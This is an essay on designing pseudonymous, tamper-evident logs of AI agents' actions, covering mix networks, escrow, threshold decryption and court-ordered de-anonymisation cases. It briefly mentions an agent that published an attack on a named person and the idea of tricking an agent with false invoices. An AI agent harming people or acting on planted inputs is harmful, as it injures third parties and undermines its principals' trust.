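In 2018 Debajyoti Das and colleagues proved that an anonymity system cannot combine strong anonymity, short delays and little extra traffic when an observer watches the whole network. Strong anonymity here means that the observer has only a negligible chance of telling senders apart. To achieve this, a system must delay messages or send dummy messages. Purdue University's *Anonymity Trilemma* summarizes the research.

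The running example shows why. To hide the bakery's record among all 1,000 principals, the mixes have to hold it until nearly all of them have submitted something. The fewer dummies they send, the longer this takes:

| Principals who submit an item each hour | Dummies per hour | Hours until fewer than one other principal is missing, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 66 |
| 20% | 100 | 31 |
| 50% | 400 | 10 |
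| 100% | 900 | 1 |

The Purdue summary calls the amount of real traffic a "fourth factor". A system that receives a million messages in a millisecond can hide each of them with almost no delay, while one that receives a few per second struggles to do so even with a one-second delay. *Comprehensive Anonymity Trilemma* (Das, Meiser and colleagues, 2020) later examined systems whose users plan their dummy traffic together. These can do better than the original result predicted, but, in the words of the subtitle, "User Coordination is not enough".

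Agents could supply a lot of real traffic. If they became busy enough for half of the 1,000 principals to have a record every hour, the mixes could hide a record among all 1,000 principals in ten hours without any dummies. The traffic would have to come from many principals, because a hundred more records from the same retailer would not add any principals to hide among.

Agents also work in bursts. The bakery's agent might do nothing all morning and then make 40 calls in five minutes. Without Chaum's equal quotas, an observer could match that burst to a pseudonym with 40 new records in a single batch. Even a quota of 40 items an hour comes to about two megabytes a day for each principal, so both the delay and the dummy items are practical for a log.

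### What tests of Nym found

Web browsing cannot tolerate an hour's delay, so Nym uses short delays and sends far more traffic to compensate. According to *Hidden Services Protocol for Mixnets* (Constantinides, Rahimi and Nonis, 2026), each of Nym's three mixes delays a packet by 50 milliseconds on average. A user's computer sends a packet about every 20 milliseconds, even when it has nothing to send. That is 180,000 packets an hour, while an hourly log with a quota of one sends a single packet.

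If a client sends packets at a constant rate, a burst of packets has to wait in a queue. Constantinides and colleagues loaded websites through a modified version of Nym on a single test server. A page that needed two packets took 2.3 seconds to load, and one that needed at least 2,953 took 98 seconds. An observer would see the same stream of packets in both cases, but if the user disconnected after each page, the stream would last longer for the larger page.

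Other researchers have nevertheless found patterns in Nym's traffic. *Shift Your Shape* describes an attacker who controls the points where a user's traffic enters and leaves the live network. When the sending rate depends on the amount of data, the attacker can use a neural network to match the traffic at the two points by its shape. *Website fingerprinting on Nym* (Jollès, Wicky and colleagues, 2026) showed that an eavesdropper near the user can often work out which web page the user is visiting. Lantern, a publisher of research summaries, reports that this attack scored 0.87 out of 1 on a Nym test network, compared with 0.94 on Tor, an anonymity network that adds no deliberate delays. On the live Nym network the score fell to 0.69, apparently because of unstable connections rather than Nym's design.

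These results do not necessarily contradict the description of a constant stream. Lantern lists routing web traffic through that stream as one defence, which suggests that the traffic under attack did not use it. *MixMatch* (Oldenburg, Juarez and colleagues, 2024) also found that dummy traffic greatly weakened the methods attackers use to link the two ends of a Tor connection. Davitt and colleagues still doubt that Nym's short delays will withstand the most complex attacks.

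A log could share its mixes with traffic that needs faster delivery. *Blending Different Latency Traffic With Beta Mixing* (2024) found that combining traffic with different delays did not harm anonymity and could improve it. But slow mixing would protect only the bakery's records. The bakery's agent needs an answer within seconds when it contacts a bank or a shop, so that traffic faces the same attacks as web browsing.

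### The company that runs the model

Chaum's mixes cannot read the sealed messages they forward, but a company that runs an AI model for its customers usually knows both who the customer is and what the request contains. When the bakery's agent asks the model how to pay for the oven, the company receives the instruction, the invoice and perhaps the delivery address, all under the bakery's account. This happens before the agent submits a record to the first mix, so mixing protects the bakery only from people who read the log later.

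Sending the requests themselves through a mix network would not solve the problem. *Mixnet · single exit*, in Nym's documentation, explains that the destination cannot see the user's internet address but can see all requests and their contents. If the agent logs in with the bakery's account, hiding the address does little, because the account identifies the bakery.

The company's knowledge also weakens the escrow. Two of the three escrow keepers must agree before anyone can recover the bakery's name from the log, but a court could order the AI company to search its own files instead. The bakery could avoid this by running a model on its own computer, or by using a service that doesn't know its customers.

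### Anonymous access to AI services

Apple introduced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone. A relay run by another company forwards each request, so Apple's servers do not see the phone's internet address. The phone attaches a single-use token with a blind signature, which proves it may use the service without showing whose phone it is. Apple designed the servers to delete each request after answering it, and it publishes their software so outside researchers can check this.

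Zero-knowledge usage credits would extend the idea to services that charge for each request. A customer pays a deposit, chooses a secret number and registers a commitment to it. For every request, the customer proves in zero knowledge that they hold one of the registered secrets and are using a ticket they have paid for. The service receives a code for each ticket, so it can detect reuse but cannot tell which customer the ticket belongs to.

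The penalty for using a ticket twice relies on a straight line, like those that divide a key among escrow keepers. Suppose the customer's secret is 4 and the ticket has slope 3, giving the line 4 + 3x modulo 11. Each request contains one point on the line, and the request's content determines x. A request with x = 1 gives the service 7, which alone reveals nothing about the secret. If the customer uses the same ticket for a request with x = 2, the service also gets 10. The two values differ by 3, which is the slope, and subtracting 3 from 7 gives the secret, 4. The service can then take the deposit.

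This exposes customers who cheat the AI company, but it doesn't help the oven seller. An agent that misdirects $18,000 may have paid for every request correctly, in which case the AI company would have no name to give the court and only the log's escrow keepers could find one. If the agent kept no log, even they could not. To prevent this, the service could accept only tokens that contain an encrypted identity, as U-Prove's escrow extension allows.

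Anonymous payment also does not hide what the requests contain. An agent typically resends the earlier conversation with every request, so the company can link the requests in a task even if each has a new token. A delivery address anywhere in the conversation would identify the bakery. Deleting the requests, as Apple does, limits how long this information exists but removes evidence that might have shown why the payment went wrong.

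### Detecting changes to the log

A hash chain makes it hard to alter records after the event. Each record contains a hash of the one before, so if somebody changed the amount in record 50, its hash would no longer match the one in record 51. Sharif's draft format uses such a chain. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a security system for agents that work across organisations, which also uses one.

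ATI places a checkpoint in front of each agent. It checks who is calling, whether the agent is running the approved model, tools and instructions, and whether the requested action is allowed. In simulations of 14 kinds of attack, these checks raised the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84%, although Nguyen and Husain inferred some of the underlying figures instead of measuring them. The checkpoint then logs each permitted action with the agent's identifier, the model, the time, the tool and a hash of the details. Recording the model would help an investigator tell whether a new version caused an error.

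When Nguyen and Husain altered entries in the log, their verification program caught every change. It missed deletions from the end of the chain because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. They also acknowledge that the logs may expose relationships and communication patterns between organisations.

In a shared private log, a separate chain for each agent would do more harm. An agent's first record in July would contain a hash of its last record in June, so anyone could see that its June and July pseudonyms belonged to the same agent. If one agent did all the bakery's work, the chain would link all 876 of its records for the year.

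The log's keeper can avoid this by signing each batch as a tree. For a batch of eight records, the keeper hashes every record, then combines the hashes in pairs to get four, then two, and finally one, called the root. To prove that record 3 is in the batch, the keeper supplies the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. Anyone can use these to recompute the root and compare it with the one the keeper signed. Each proof for a batch of 100 records needs only seven hashes, or 224 bytes. The tree connects the bakery's record to the other records from that hour, but not to the bakery's records from other hours.

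Agent Flight Recorder, which uses both chains and trees, also links the batches. If Mₜ is the root for batch t, it computes

Rₜ = H(Mₜ, Rₜ₋₁)

where H is the hash function. Removing a whole batch would break this chain. The remaining danger is a keeper who shows the seller one version of the log and the bakery another, each consistent in itself. To expose this, the system publishes every Rₜ on a public blockchain, where both parties can check that they have the same value.

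Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these protections by tampering with an artificial log of 10,000 records at ten different positions:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and public roots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a record | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting a record | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering records | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing two versions of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

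The chain alone could not reveal whether the final record had been edited or deleted, because no later record contained its hash. The full system typically added about 48 microseconds per record. Publishing an hourly root for the running example would cost about $20 a year at the fees Bindschaedler and colleagues assumed for a low-cost blockchain.

Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts each record's details with a separate key, which it derives from a key for the whole batch. The operator can therefore give an auditor the keys to some records without exposing the rest. But if a court forced the operator to hand over the batch key, the recipient could decrypt every record in the batch, including those of other principals in a shared log.

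### Finding lost records

A signed tree protects records once they reach the log, but a mix might lose one on the way. After each batch, the bakery's agent should check that its record arrived. Asking the keeper about that record would reveal which one it had sent, so the agent should instead download the hashes of all 100 records, which take up only 3,200 bytes.

If the record is missing, the agent can use Chaum's receipts and the signed batches to find the mix that lost it, and needs to reveal only the step where the item disappeared. Suppose the consumer group's mix received the bakery's item but did not output it. The agent can show that the sealed item is in the auditing firm's signed batch, reveal the random string for that layer, and point out that the contents are missing from the final batch. This doesn't show which computer originally submitted the item, so the agent can complain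 through the mixes without identifying the bakery.

Principals can also test the mixes even when none of their own records are missing. Diaz, Halpin and Kiayias (2024), in *Decentralized Reliability Estimation for Low-Latency Mixnets*, propose test packets that mixes cannot distinguish from ordinary ones. The senders later reveal which packets were tests, and anyone can count how many arrived. In the running example, principals could reveal 20 of the 900 dummies in each batch. If a mix lost 1% of all items at random, the chance of all 480 tests in a day arriving would be less than 1%. The principals who sent the 20 dummies would drop out of that hour's anonymity set, so revealing all 900 would defeat the purpose of sending them.

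Diaz and colleagues chose sampling because existing methods of proving that a mix has handled every item correctly add minutes or hours of delay. That delay would make browsing impossible, but a log sent in hourly batches could probably tolerate it and get a proof for every item instead of an estimate.

If the bakery doesn't want to complain, the seller can look for the record using the identifier the bakery's agent supplied at purchase. If the seller waits for the hourly batch before shipping the oven, the bakery has to make sure the record arrives.

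### Actions that nobody recorded

Chains and trees, like Chaum's receipts, cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. They suggest that secure hardware could later help by proving to outsiders that the gateway handling an agent's actions runs a known recording program. ATI has the same limit, since it logs only the actions that pass through its own checkpoint.

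The remedy is to have more than one party keep records. In the design by Kühlewind and Birkholz, the agent's side records what it was trying to do, and each service the agent calls separately records the request it received. The two kinds of record have different strengths:

| | Record by the agent's software | Record by the service |
|---|---|---|
| What it can show | The instruction, the approval and every service involved in the task | The requests to that service and what it did in response |
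| Who controls it | Usually the principal, who may be at fault | A separate company, which may also be a party to the dispute |
| How it identifies the principal | By pseudonym | Often by name, as at a bank |

In the running example, the bank would have a record of the $18,000 transfer even if the bakery's agent had none. An auditor who could compare the bank's records with the agent's would notice that the agent's record was missing. But the bank's record might not show where the agent got the account number, so it cannot replace the agent's own.

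To compare the bank's record with the one in the log, the auditor needs something that appears in both, but anything they share can also link the bakery's name at the bank to its pseudonym in the log. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, or encrypting the identifier so that only a particular auditor can read it. That auditor could then link names to pseudonyms without going through the escrow keepers, so the log would have to restrict the auditor's power as carefully as it restricts the keepers'.

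Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that their design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties conspire. The design also needs services to have a reason to take part. A bank already keeps records of its customers' payments, and the oven seller has $18,000 at stake. The website that published an agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh had no comparable reason to demand a record. It could have held the article until a record appeared in the next hourly batch, but few websites would delay every post by an hour to protect people who are not their customers.

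## Revealing one identity on a court order

In the running example, the seller has proved that the payment went to the wrong account, and the court has read the messages and found that the bakery's agent made the mistake. The escrow keepers must now reveal the bakery's name without exposing the other 999 principals. Ideally, they would not learn the name themselves.

In *Revocable Anonymity* (2006), Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath designed such a procedure for mix networks that carry internet traffic. German law already required anonymity services to release connection data in certain cases, and a new EU directive could force them to store such data on every user. The paper credits the idea to Julius Mittenzwei, who asked how a mix operator could help identify a sender without learning anything about that person.

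### Logging in and signing

The design adds a certifier, which signs users' certificates blindly, and a verifier after the last mix, which checks every message that comes out. The mixes also serve as escrow keepers, and any k of the n mixes can together reveal an identity.

Before sending anything, a user logs in:

1. The user connects openly to a mix that grants access. The mix sees the user's internet address and signs a temporary certificate confirming it.
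2. The user invents a pseudonym, signs a statement linking it to the address, and encrypts the address and the statement with the mixes' joint public key.
3. The certifier puts a blind signature on the pseudonym and the encrypted address together. To check that the address is correct, the certifier can ask for many blinded candidates and make the user reveal the contents of all but one.
4. The user comes back through the mixes, so that nobody sees the address, presents the signed certificate and receives a key for making group signatures.

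With 40 candidates, a user who put a false address in one of them would escape detection one time in 40. Each candidate needs a different pseudonym, because otherwise the certifier would learn which pseudonym the user will use.

The user signs every message with the group key, and the verifier drops any message without a valid signature. The operators can exempt destinations, such as a voting machine, so people can still reach them with unconditional anonymity.

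### From the order to the name

The court order contains the public key of the agency that may read the identity, and a rule that classifies every message as suspicious or good. When a suspicious message arrives, the parties proceed as follows:

1. The verifier shows the message, its signature and the order to the mixes.
2. At least k mixes check that the message fits the rule and open the group signature. This gives them the pseudonym and the certificate with the encrypted address. They also produce a proof that they have found the right pseudonym.
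3. The verifier checks the proof and asks k mixes to convert the encrypted address. Each mix checks the order, the signature and the proof again.
4. The k mixes change the encryption from their own key to the agency's key without decrypting the address, and prove that the contents are still the same.
5. The agency repeats the checks, decrypts the address and verifies the user's signed statement.

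The conversion builds on the threshold decryption in the earlier example, where all arithmetic was modulo 23. The pair (9, 18) hid the bakery's escrow pseudonym, 16. Keepers 1 and 2 recovered it by dividing 18 by 18² ÷ 12. Suppose the court's private key is 3, so its public key is 2³ = 8. The keepers can convert the pair for the court like this:

- Keeper 1 picks a random number, 2, and computes 2² = 4 and 8² ÷ 18² = 9.
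- Keeper 2 picks 8, and computes 2⁸ = 3 and 8⁸ × 12 = 2.
- Multiplying the keepers' first results gives 4 × 3 = 12. Multiplying the old 18 by their second results gives 18 × 9 × 2 = 324, which is 2.

The new pair is (12, 2). Working modulo 23, the court computes 12³ = 3 and divides 2 by 3 to get 16, since 16 × 3 = 48 = 2. Neither keeper has seen the 16. Petersen (2018) proposed threshold decryption for pseudonymous logs, which also avoids reassembling the secret key. Without a conversion, however, whoever combines the keepers' results can read the identity.

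The court still has to ask an organisation that holds the registry's table who number 16 is, and that organisation then learns which business the court is investigating. Köpsell and colleagues' design requires a similar extra step. An internet address identifies only a connection, so the police need a further court order to get the customer's name from the internet provider. An agent log can avoid this step by encrypting the name itself in the certificate.

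### Five requirements and what they depend on

Köpsell and colleagues set five requirements for their design. Each of them holds only under certain conditions:

| Requirement | How the design meets it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It must be possible to identify the sender of any suspicious message without the sender's help | Every message has a signature that leads to an encrypted address | The verifier lets no unsigned message through and reports suspicious ones |
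| Identifying one user must leave the others anonymous | A group signature hides which member signed | Fewer than k mixes conspire |
| Nobody can attribute a message to the wrong user | The user signs a statement, and the mixes prove each step | Nobody can forge signatures, and the user doesn't conspire with the mix that grants access |
| Only the agency learns the address | The certifier signs blindly, and the mixes convert the address without decrypting it | Fewer than k mixes conspire, and users join the group anonymously |
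| Opening must fit the anonymity service's own trust model | It takes k mixes, the number that could break the service's anonymity by conspiring | The operators choose k correctly |

The fourth requirement depends on the certifier, because if users joined the group under their internet addresses, the mixes that opened a signature would have both the message and the sender's address.

A verifier could protect a sender by blocking suspicious messages instead of reporting them. Köpsell and colleagues concede they cannot generally prevent this. In an agent log, the seller would notice a blocked record if they waited for it to appear before shipping the oven.

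### Opening the $18,000 record

In the running example, the log's keeper acts as the verifier and the registry as the certifier. Three escrow keepers, separate from the mix operators, open the escrowed identity. The record already shows the bakery's June pseudonym, so the keepers can skip the group signature and go straight to the certificate for that pseudonym. The court order contains the court's public key and the identifier of one record.

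| Party | What it does | What it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Gives the court the identifier and the evidence | The bakery's name, if the court discloses it |
| Court | Issues the order and decrypts the name | The name, and which 73 or so records the bakery's agents made in June |
| Log's keeper | Finds the record and the certificate | That a court is interested in this pseudonym |
| Two escrow keepers | Check the order and convert the encrypted name | That a court is interested in this pseudonym |
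| Third escrow keeper, registry and mix operators | Nothing | Nothing |
| Bakery | Nothing | Nothing, until somebody notifies it |

The keepers can also convert the details encrypted with key A so that the court can read the agents' messages about the payment without the keepers seeing them.

The keepers' checks show that the record fits the order, but not that the order is justified. An order could also cover every payment between $10,000 and $25,000. If 5% of the year's 876,000 records fell in that range, the order would open 43,800 of them. Köpsell and colleagues recommend that only human representatives of the mix operators be able to start an opening, which would give someone a chance to object.

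### How this differs from Chaum's disclosure

In Chaum's 1981 procedure, the mixes reveal random strings, and anyone who checks them can find the application. With escrow, the user encrypts the identity in advance, so the mixes can discard the strings after each batch and keep only their decryption keys. Outsiders can check the proofs without learning the identity.

Chaum's method needs every operator to help reveal an identity, while Köpsell and colleagues allow any k of n. But their fifth requirement sets k at the number of operators who would have to conspire to break the anonymity, which in a cascade is all of them. The running example doesn't follow this rule, since its cascade has three mixes but two escrow keepers can reveal a name.

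If the three mix operators also served as escrow keepers, and all three had to cooperate to reveal an identity, the bakery would not have to trust anyone new. In *Revocable anonymous access to the Internet*, Claessens, Díaz and colleagues (2002) instead require the cooperation of a trusted party outside the anonymity service, so the mix operators cannot name anyone on their own. They also consider dividing the power to reveal identities among the operators, but point out that this conflicts with their requirement.

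### Past and future actions

A court order can make the keepers decrypt an identity only if the record contains one in encrypted form. Suppose the log began requiring escrow on 1 June, and the seller complains about a payment in May. The May record has a pseudonym and a valid signature but no encrypted name, so the keepers have nothing to decrypt. The court can identify the bakery only if somebody kept another link between it and the pseudonym.

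Even with escrow, the procedure that Köpsell and colleagues describe applies only to messages sent after the court order, because the verifier receives the order first and then watches for messages that fit it. This could catch a fraudster who uses the same account every week, but the oven payment happened only once, before anyone had a reason to go to court. If the verifier had checked the signature in June and thrown it away, an order in September could not reveal who signed.

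An agent log keeps its signed records, so the keepers can carry out a September court order about a June payment if they still have the certificate and the old keys. Köpsell and colleagues replace the signing keys after short periods, so somebody would have to archive whatever is needed to open old signatures.

Claessens and colleagues designed their system to trace past connections. A management organisation checks each user's identity, issues a ticket with a fair blind signature, and stores the identity with its record of the signing. When the user later opens a connection, the last mix reports the ticket and destination to the organisation, which stores them too. The organisation needs the trusted party's help to match the ticket to the user. Claessens and colleagues expected the stored data to be enormous if the system covered all internet traffic, so they suggested limiting it to particular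 services. An agent log already stores its records and would need only a little extra space for each encrypted name.

A court might sometimes identify the bakery without escrow by ordering the university to hand over its hourly lists of submitters. If principals sent no dummies, the lists for four batches containing the bakery's pseudonym would usually be enough.

Claessens and colleagues warn that people with bad intentions may avoid a traceable channel, leaving only well-behaved users open to identification. They doubt that anyone could force users to stay on the channel.

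### How many escrow keepers should have to agree

Raising the threshold makes improper openings harder but lawful openings more likely to fail. Suppose each of three keepers gives way to an improper request, such as a bribe or a threat, with probability 0.1, independently of the others. With a threshold of two, the chance that enough keepers give way is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%. With a threshold of three, the chance is 0.1³ = 0.1%.

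Suppose also that each keeper is unavailable for a lawful request with probability 0.1. If opening the record requires two of the three keepers, lawful requests fail 2.8% of the time. If it requires all three, they fail 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time. The last column of the table assumes that one improper request in ten comes from a state that can compel every keeper to comply.

| Threshold | Improper request succeeds | Lawful request fails | Improper request succeeds, with some state compulsion |
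|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 27.1% | 0.1% | 34.4% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.1% | 27.1% | 10.1% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 10.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% | 10.0% |

Wrongly revealing a name is worse than failing to reveal one on a valid order, because a court can try again if a keeper's office is closed for a week, but a name revealed to a blackmailer can't be made secret again. The risk of wrongful disclosure also grows with repeated attempts. Someone who made 25 improper requests would have a 51% chance of at least one success if two of three keepers had to agree, compared with 2.5% if all three did. This favours a high threshold, unless keepers are likely to lose their keys permanently. Requiring three out of five makes both kinds of error less likely than requiring two out of three, but the log's operator would have to find five independent organisations.

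No threshold protects against a state that can compel all the keepers. In the table, such a state makes one in ten improper requests, so at least 10% of them succeed at any threshold. If the state made all of them, all would succeed.

Placing the three keepers in different countries removes this shared weakness, as long as the governments don't cooperate. But a lawful order from the bakery's own country would bind only one keeper. If that keeper always obeyed and each foreign keeper helped in half of all cases, the order would fail to reveal the identity 25% of the time with a threshold of two and 75% of the time with a threshold of three.

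### Letting suspicious events reveal the name

Suspicious activity can also trigger identification, without a court order. Biskup and Flegel (2000), in *On Pseudonymization of Audit Data for Intrusion Detection*, proposed a method for systems that monitor an organisation's computers for attacks. They did not want to rely on outside parties to decide when to identify someone, so they tied identification to a threshold of suspicion. Each pseudonym also serves as a share of the secret that reveals the user's identity. An analyst who collects enough shares from suspicious events can compute the identity.

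In *Technischer Datenschutz für IDS und FDS durch Pseudonymisierung*, Flegel, Raabe and Wacker (2009) applied the idea to attacks that follow a known pattern. If the pattern has four steps, the system encrypts the employee's identity and splits the key into at least four shares, one for each step. The security administrator receives a share whenever the employee carries out a step, and can decrypt the identity once the pattern is complete.

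Several appointed people hold the shares needed to identify someone whose suspicious behaviour fits no known pattern, and they have to act together. Flegel and colleagues did not want to send every case to these people. With their limited time, the appointed people would have to set such a high standard for identifying someone that security would suffer.

A program could count the payments in an agent log that went to accounts that don't match the invoice. Suppose one of 1,000 principals has a faulty agent that misdirects one payment in every 100 records. The program flags all of these payments, but it also wrongly flags one in every 1,000 records from the other 999 principals. Each principal has 73 records a month, and the program counts flags separately for each monthly pseudonym.

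| Flags needed in one month | Average wait until the log names the faulty agent's principal | Mistaken openings a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | About 840 |
| 2 | 6 months | About 30 |
| 3 | 27 months | Fewer than 1 |

A threshold high enough to protect innocent principals would not help the oven seller, who lost $18,000 in a single payment. A judge can order an identity revealed after one event because the judge can look at the evidence. But if a court took eight months, the two-flag rule would usually be faster against an agent that kept making the same error.

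More accurate detection would not remove every false alarm, because innocent behaviour can fit the rule exactly. *Non-interactive Distributed Encryption* (Galindo and Hoepman, 2011) gives the example of Dutch thieves who cut open the canvas of parked trucks to look for valuable cargo. The thieves visit many parking places along one highway in a day. A camera at each entrance could therefore encrypt every number plate so that the police can read a plate only after it has appeared at enough different places. Galindo and Hoepman note that police cars have similar driving patterns.

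They still prefer technical rules to legal ones. They argue that once a system can collect information, officials eventually ask for more power to use it, and that a rule built into the encryption can't change without a redesign. Court-ordered escrow lacks this protection, because the keepers can open any record that an order describes. But a built-in rule can't make an exception for the police cars, and its designers would have to know in advance what kinds of harm agents will cause.

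Automatic opening is also easier to abuse when the suspect is an AI agent. A competitor who wanted to know who was behind a pseudonym could trick the bakery's agent into making two suspicious payments by sending it two false invoices. Galindo and Hoepman's scheme counts only observations from different places. A log could similarly require complaints from different sellers, but the competitor might recruit a second seller.

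The flags could instead alert an auditor, who would examine the records and apply for a court order if the records looked suspicious. With a threshold of two, the auditor would receive about 30 false alarms a year and could dismiss them without learning anyone's name.

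## What happened when authorities demanded names from anonymity services

In the oven example, a careful judge sends a precise order to several independent escrow keepers, who check it before they act. Few real demands for names have gone this smoothly. The best-documented demands were made to a remailer run by one man and to a German mix cascade. Courts and police now make similar demands of companies that run AI models.

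### One operator with one table of names

Johan Helsingius, a Finnish networking specialist, ran the anonymous remailer anon.penet.fi in his spare time from 1993 to 1996. The service replaced the sender's address on an e-mail with a code number. It also kept a table of code numbers and real addresses so that people could reply. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Internet Figure Pulls Plug on His Anonymity Service*, the only link between the code numbers and the addresses was on a computer in Helsingius's home. He was therefore the only mix operator and the only escrow keeper.

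In early 1995, the Church of Scientology complained to the Helsinki police that a user had stolen a file from one of its computers in California. As Akst reported in *The Helsinki Incident and the Right to Anonymity*, the police served a search warrant that would have let them seize Helsingius's computer, which held the identities of 200,000 people. Helsingius and his attorney negotiated, and on 8 February he gave the police only the identity they wanted. The system's design did not protect the other users. If Helsingius had encrypted each address with a key divided among several escrow keepers, the police could have taken the computer without learning any of the addresses.

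Within the hour, Helsingius said, a Scientology representative told him that the church had the name, presumably from the police. The "name" was an e-mail address at the California Institute of Technology. According to Newman's *The Church of Scientology vs. anon.penet.fi* (1996), private investigators went to the university the same day. The university refused to tell them whose address it was but told Los Angeles police detectives, who promised to keep the name to themselves. The church still seems to have contacted the user soon afterwards. Once an agency has decrypted an identity, encryption can't prevent the agency from passing it on.

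In June 1996 the police asked for the identities behind two more accounts, which had posted Scientology texts to public discussion groups. According to the press release *Johan Helsingius Gets Injunction in Scientology Case* (1996), Helsingius argued that the Finnish constitution protected confidential messages and that the police could not break this secrecy to investigate a minor offence. On 22 August the Helsinki District Court ordered him to comply. It reasoned that a witness cannot withhold information and that the law does not protect messages sent to a public group. A court could reason the same way about an agent log that many people can read, even though the log identifies the bakery only by a pseudonym.

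Eight days later, in *Johan Helsingius closes his Internet remailer* (1996), Helsingius announced that he was shutting down the service, which had over half a million users. He told the Los Angeles Times that suspicion of even a minor crime would now be enough to get a sender's name, and that he "would be running to the courtroom all the time". Authorities in an Asian country were also looking for a user who had criticised a former minister. An escrow keeper under similar pressure might also resign.

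The appeal court temporarily blocked the order on 20 September. According to *Julf ordered to reveal anon IDs* (Huge Cajones Remailer, 1997), an anonymous message to a mailing list, the court upheld the order on 4 June 1997. Helsingius could still appeal to the Supreme Court. By then, the second demand had lasted a year. The first took only days, because the police could have seized the computer before any court heard an appeal.

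### A court order for a working cascade

AN.ON, a German service for anonymous web browsing, was much closer to Chaum's design. Its users ran a program called JAP, which sent their requests through a cascade of mixes. Universities in Dresden and Berlin ran the project with the privacy authority of the state of Schleswig-Holstein. *Report on the Criminal Justice Process against "AN.ON"* (Bäumler, Federrath and Golembiewski, 2003) is the project's own account of its first court order. Federrath later helped design the procedure that Köpsell and colleagues published.

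On 23 June 2003, police in the state of Hesse asked for a user's internet address in a child pornography case. The privacy authority replied that AN.ON stored no such data. Before the reply arrived, an officer asked the project's staff whether they could identify a user in future by watching for visits to a particular web address. They said they could, but only if a judge ordered it. The partners decided to obey lawful orders and added a tracing function to the mix software.

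Sections 100a and 100b of the German code of criminal procedure allowed police to monitor future communications, but only for crimes on a fixed list. Sections 100g and 100h covered connection data that a provider already had, and their requirements were easier to meet. The privacy authority told the federal police, who had taken over the case, that they needed an order under Sections 100a and 100b. Four days later, the federal police faxed an order based on Sections 100g and 100h. The authority appealed at once, but the appeal did not suspend the order, so AN.ON had to start tracing.

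Escrow keepers could face the same demands. Requiring human approval for each opening would let them object, but AN.ON's objection made no immediate difference.

The order was also badly drafted. It called for information on all communications of the internet address 141.76.1.122 until 2 October, but this was one of AN.ON's own addresses, which sent its users' requests to the web. Taken literally, the order covered everyone who used the service through that address. The police wanted to know about visits to a single site, which they had named only in a cover letter. The partners chose to read the two documents together. In the running example, the equivalent would be an order that gave the log's address instead of the identifier of the $18,000 record. A program that checked orders strictly would reject it, and a keeper who obeyed it literally would expose all 1,000 principals.

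The operators entered the site's address in the last mix of the cascade so that the system would log the internet address of any visitor and the time of the visit. AN.ON's *JAP and Crime Prevention* explains that a marked connection can be followed back to its source only with every mix in the cascade. But Dresden's university ran all the mixes in the default cascade, which most people used, so there was no independent operator who could refuse.

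AN.ON told its users nothing, because the law generally forbade operators to discuss a current investigation. But users found the tracing function in the project's published source code. An unrelated compulsory software update at about the same time made them more suspicious. Bäumler and colleagues later called the silence a mistake. *Net anonymity service un-backdoored*, an article on the technology news site The Register, suggested that the operators could have posted a warning, tipped off the foreign press or switched off the affected servers in protest.

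A higher court in Frankfurt suspended the order on 11 July. The decision did not reach the privacy authority until 26 August, 46 days later, because of a "technical mistake", according to an attached note. AN.ON then immediately turned off the logging function, which had recorded only one visit. That visit took place during the 46-day delay, so it would not have been logged if the decision had arrived on time.

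AN.ON refused to give the police this record, so they got a search warrant from the lower court. On Saturday 30 August, officers went to the home of the director of the Dresden institute. They apparently threatened to confiscate the computers that ran the service, according to *German anonymiser raided by police* (2003), a report by the digital rights group EDRi. AN.ON gave up the record under protest. On 15 September the higher court reversed the original order, ruling that sections 100g and 100h apply only to data that a provider already collects. The police had already held the record for two weeks, and AN.ON's separate complaint about the search was still undecided.

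An operator may therefore win on appeal and still fail to protect the user. The police were able to bypass the dispute because anyone who held the file could read the logged address. The police could not have read an encrypted address in escrow without the keepers' help.

Afterwards, the partners decided to obey valid orders under section 100a, which last up to three months and can be extended, but refused to log everyone's traffic as a precaution. They also decided to make it technically impossible to trace all users at once. They found no legal way to tell users that the tracing function was active.

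AN.ON reported only one surveillance order for 2006. It covered a few exactly specified web addresses, and the operators stopped monitoring them when the order expired after a month. It was much better drafted than the 2003 order, but one order is too little evidence to tell whether the courts had learned to write them well.

### A court that wanted the whole log

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they asked for ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduces their articles, not to identify users. The case matters for agent logs because the court treated users' conversations as evidence about the company that stored them.

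In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to order OpenAI to keep every log. On 13 May, Wang's *Order* (2025) required the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if users had asked for their deletion or privacy laws might require it. A private agent log also depends on deleting data, such as the mixes' random strings and the registry's old rows. A court could order the operators to keep this data if they were technically able to.

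Two ChatGPT users tried to intervene and failed, as Belanger (2025) reported in *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users*. Wang rejected the first user's request because the user was acting for his company and should have hired a lawyer. On 26 June, District Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data in IP Suit* (2025), Stein found it reasonable to infer that some users delete conversations because they are using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

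The duty to keep new logs lasted until 26 September, about four and a half months. Under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Conversations that users elsewhere had deleted remained in storage because of a lawsuit those users were not part of.

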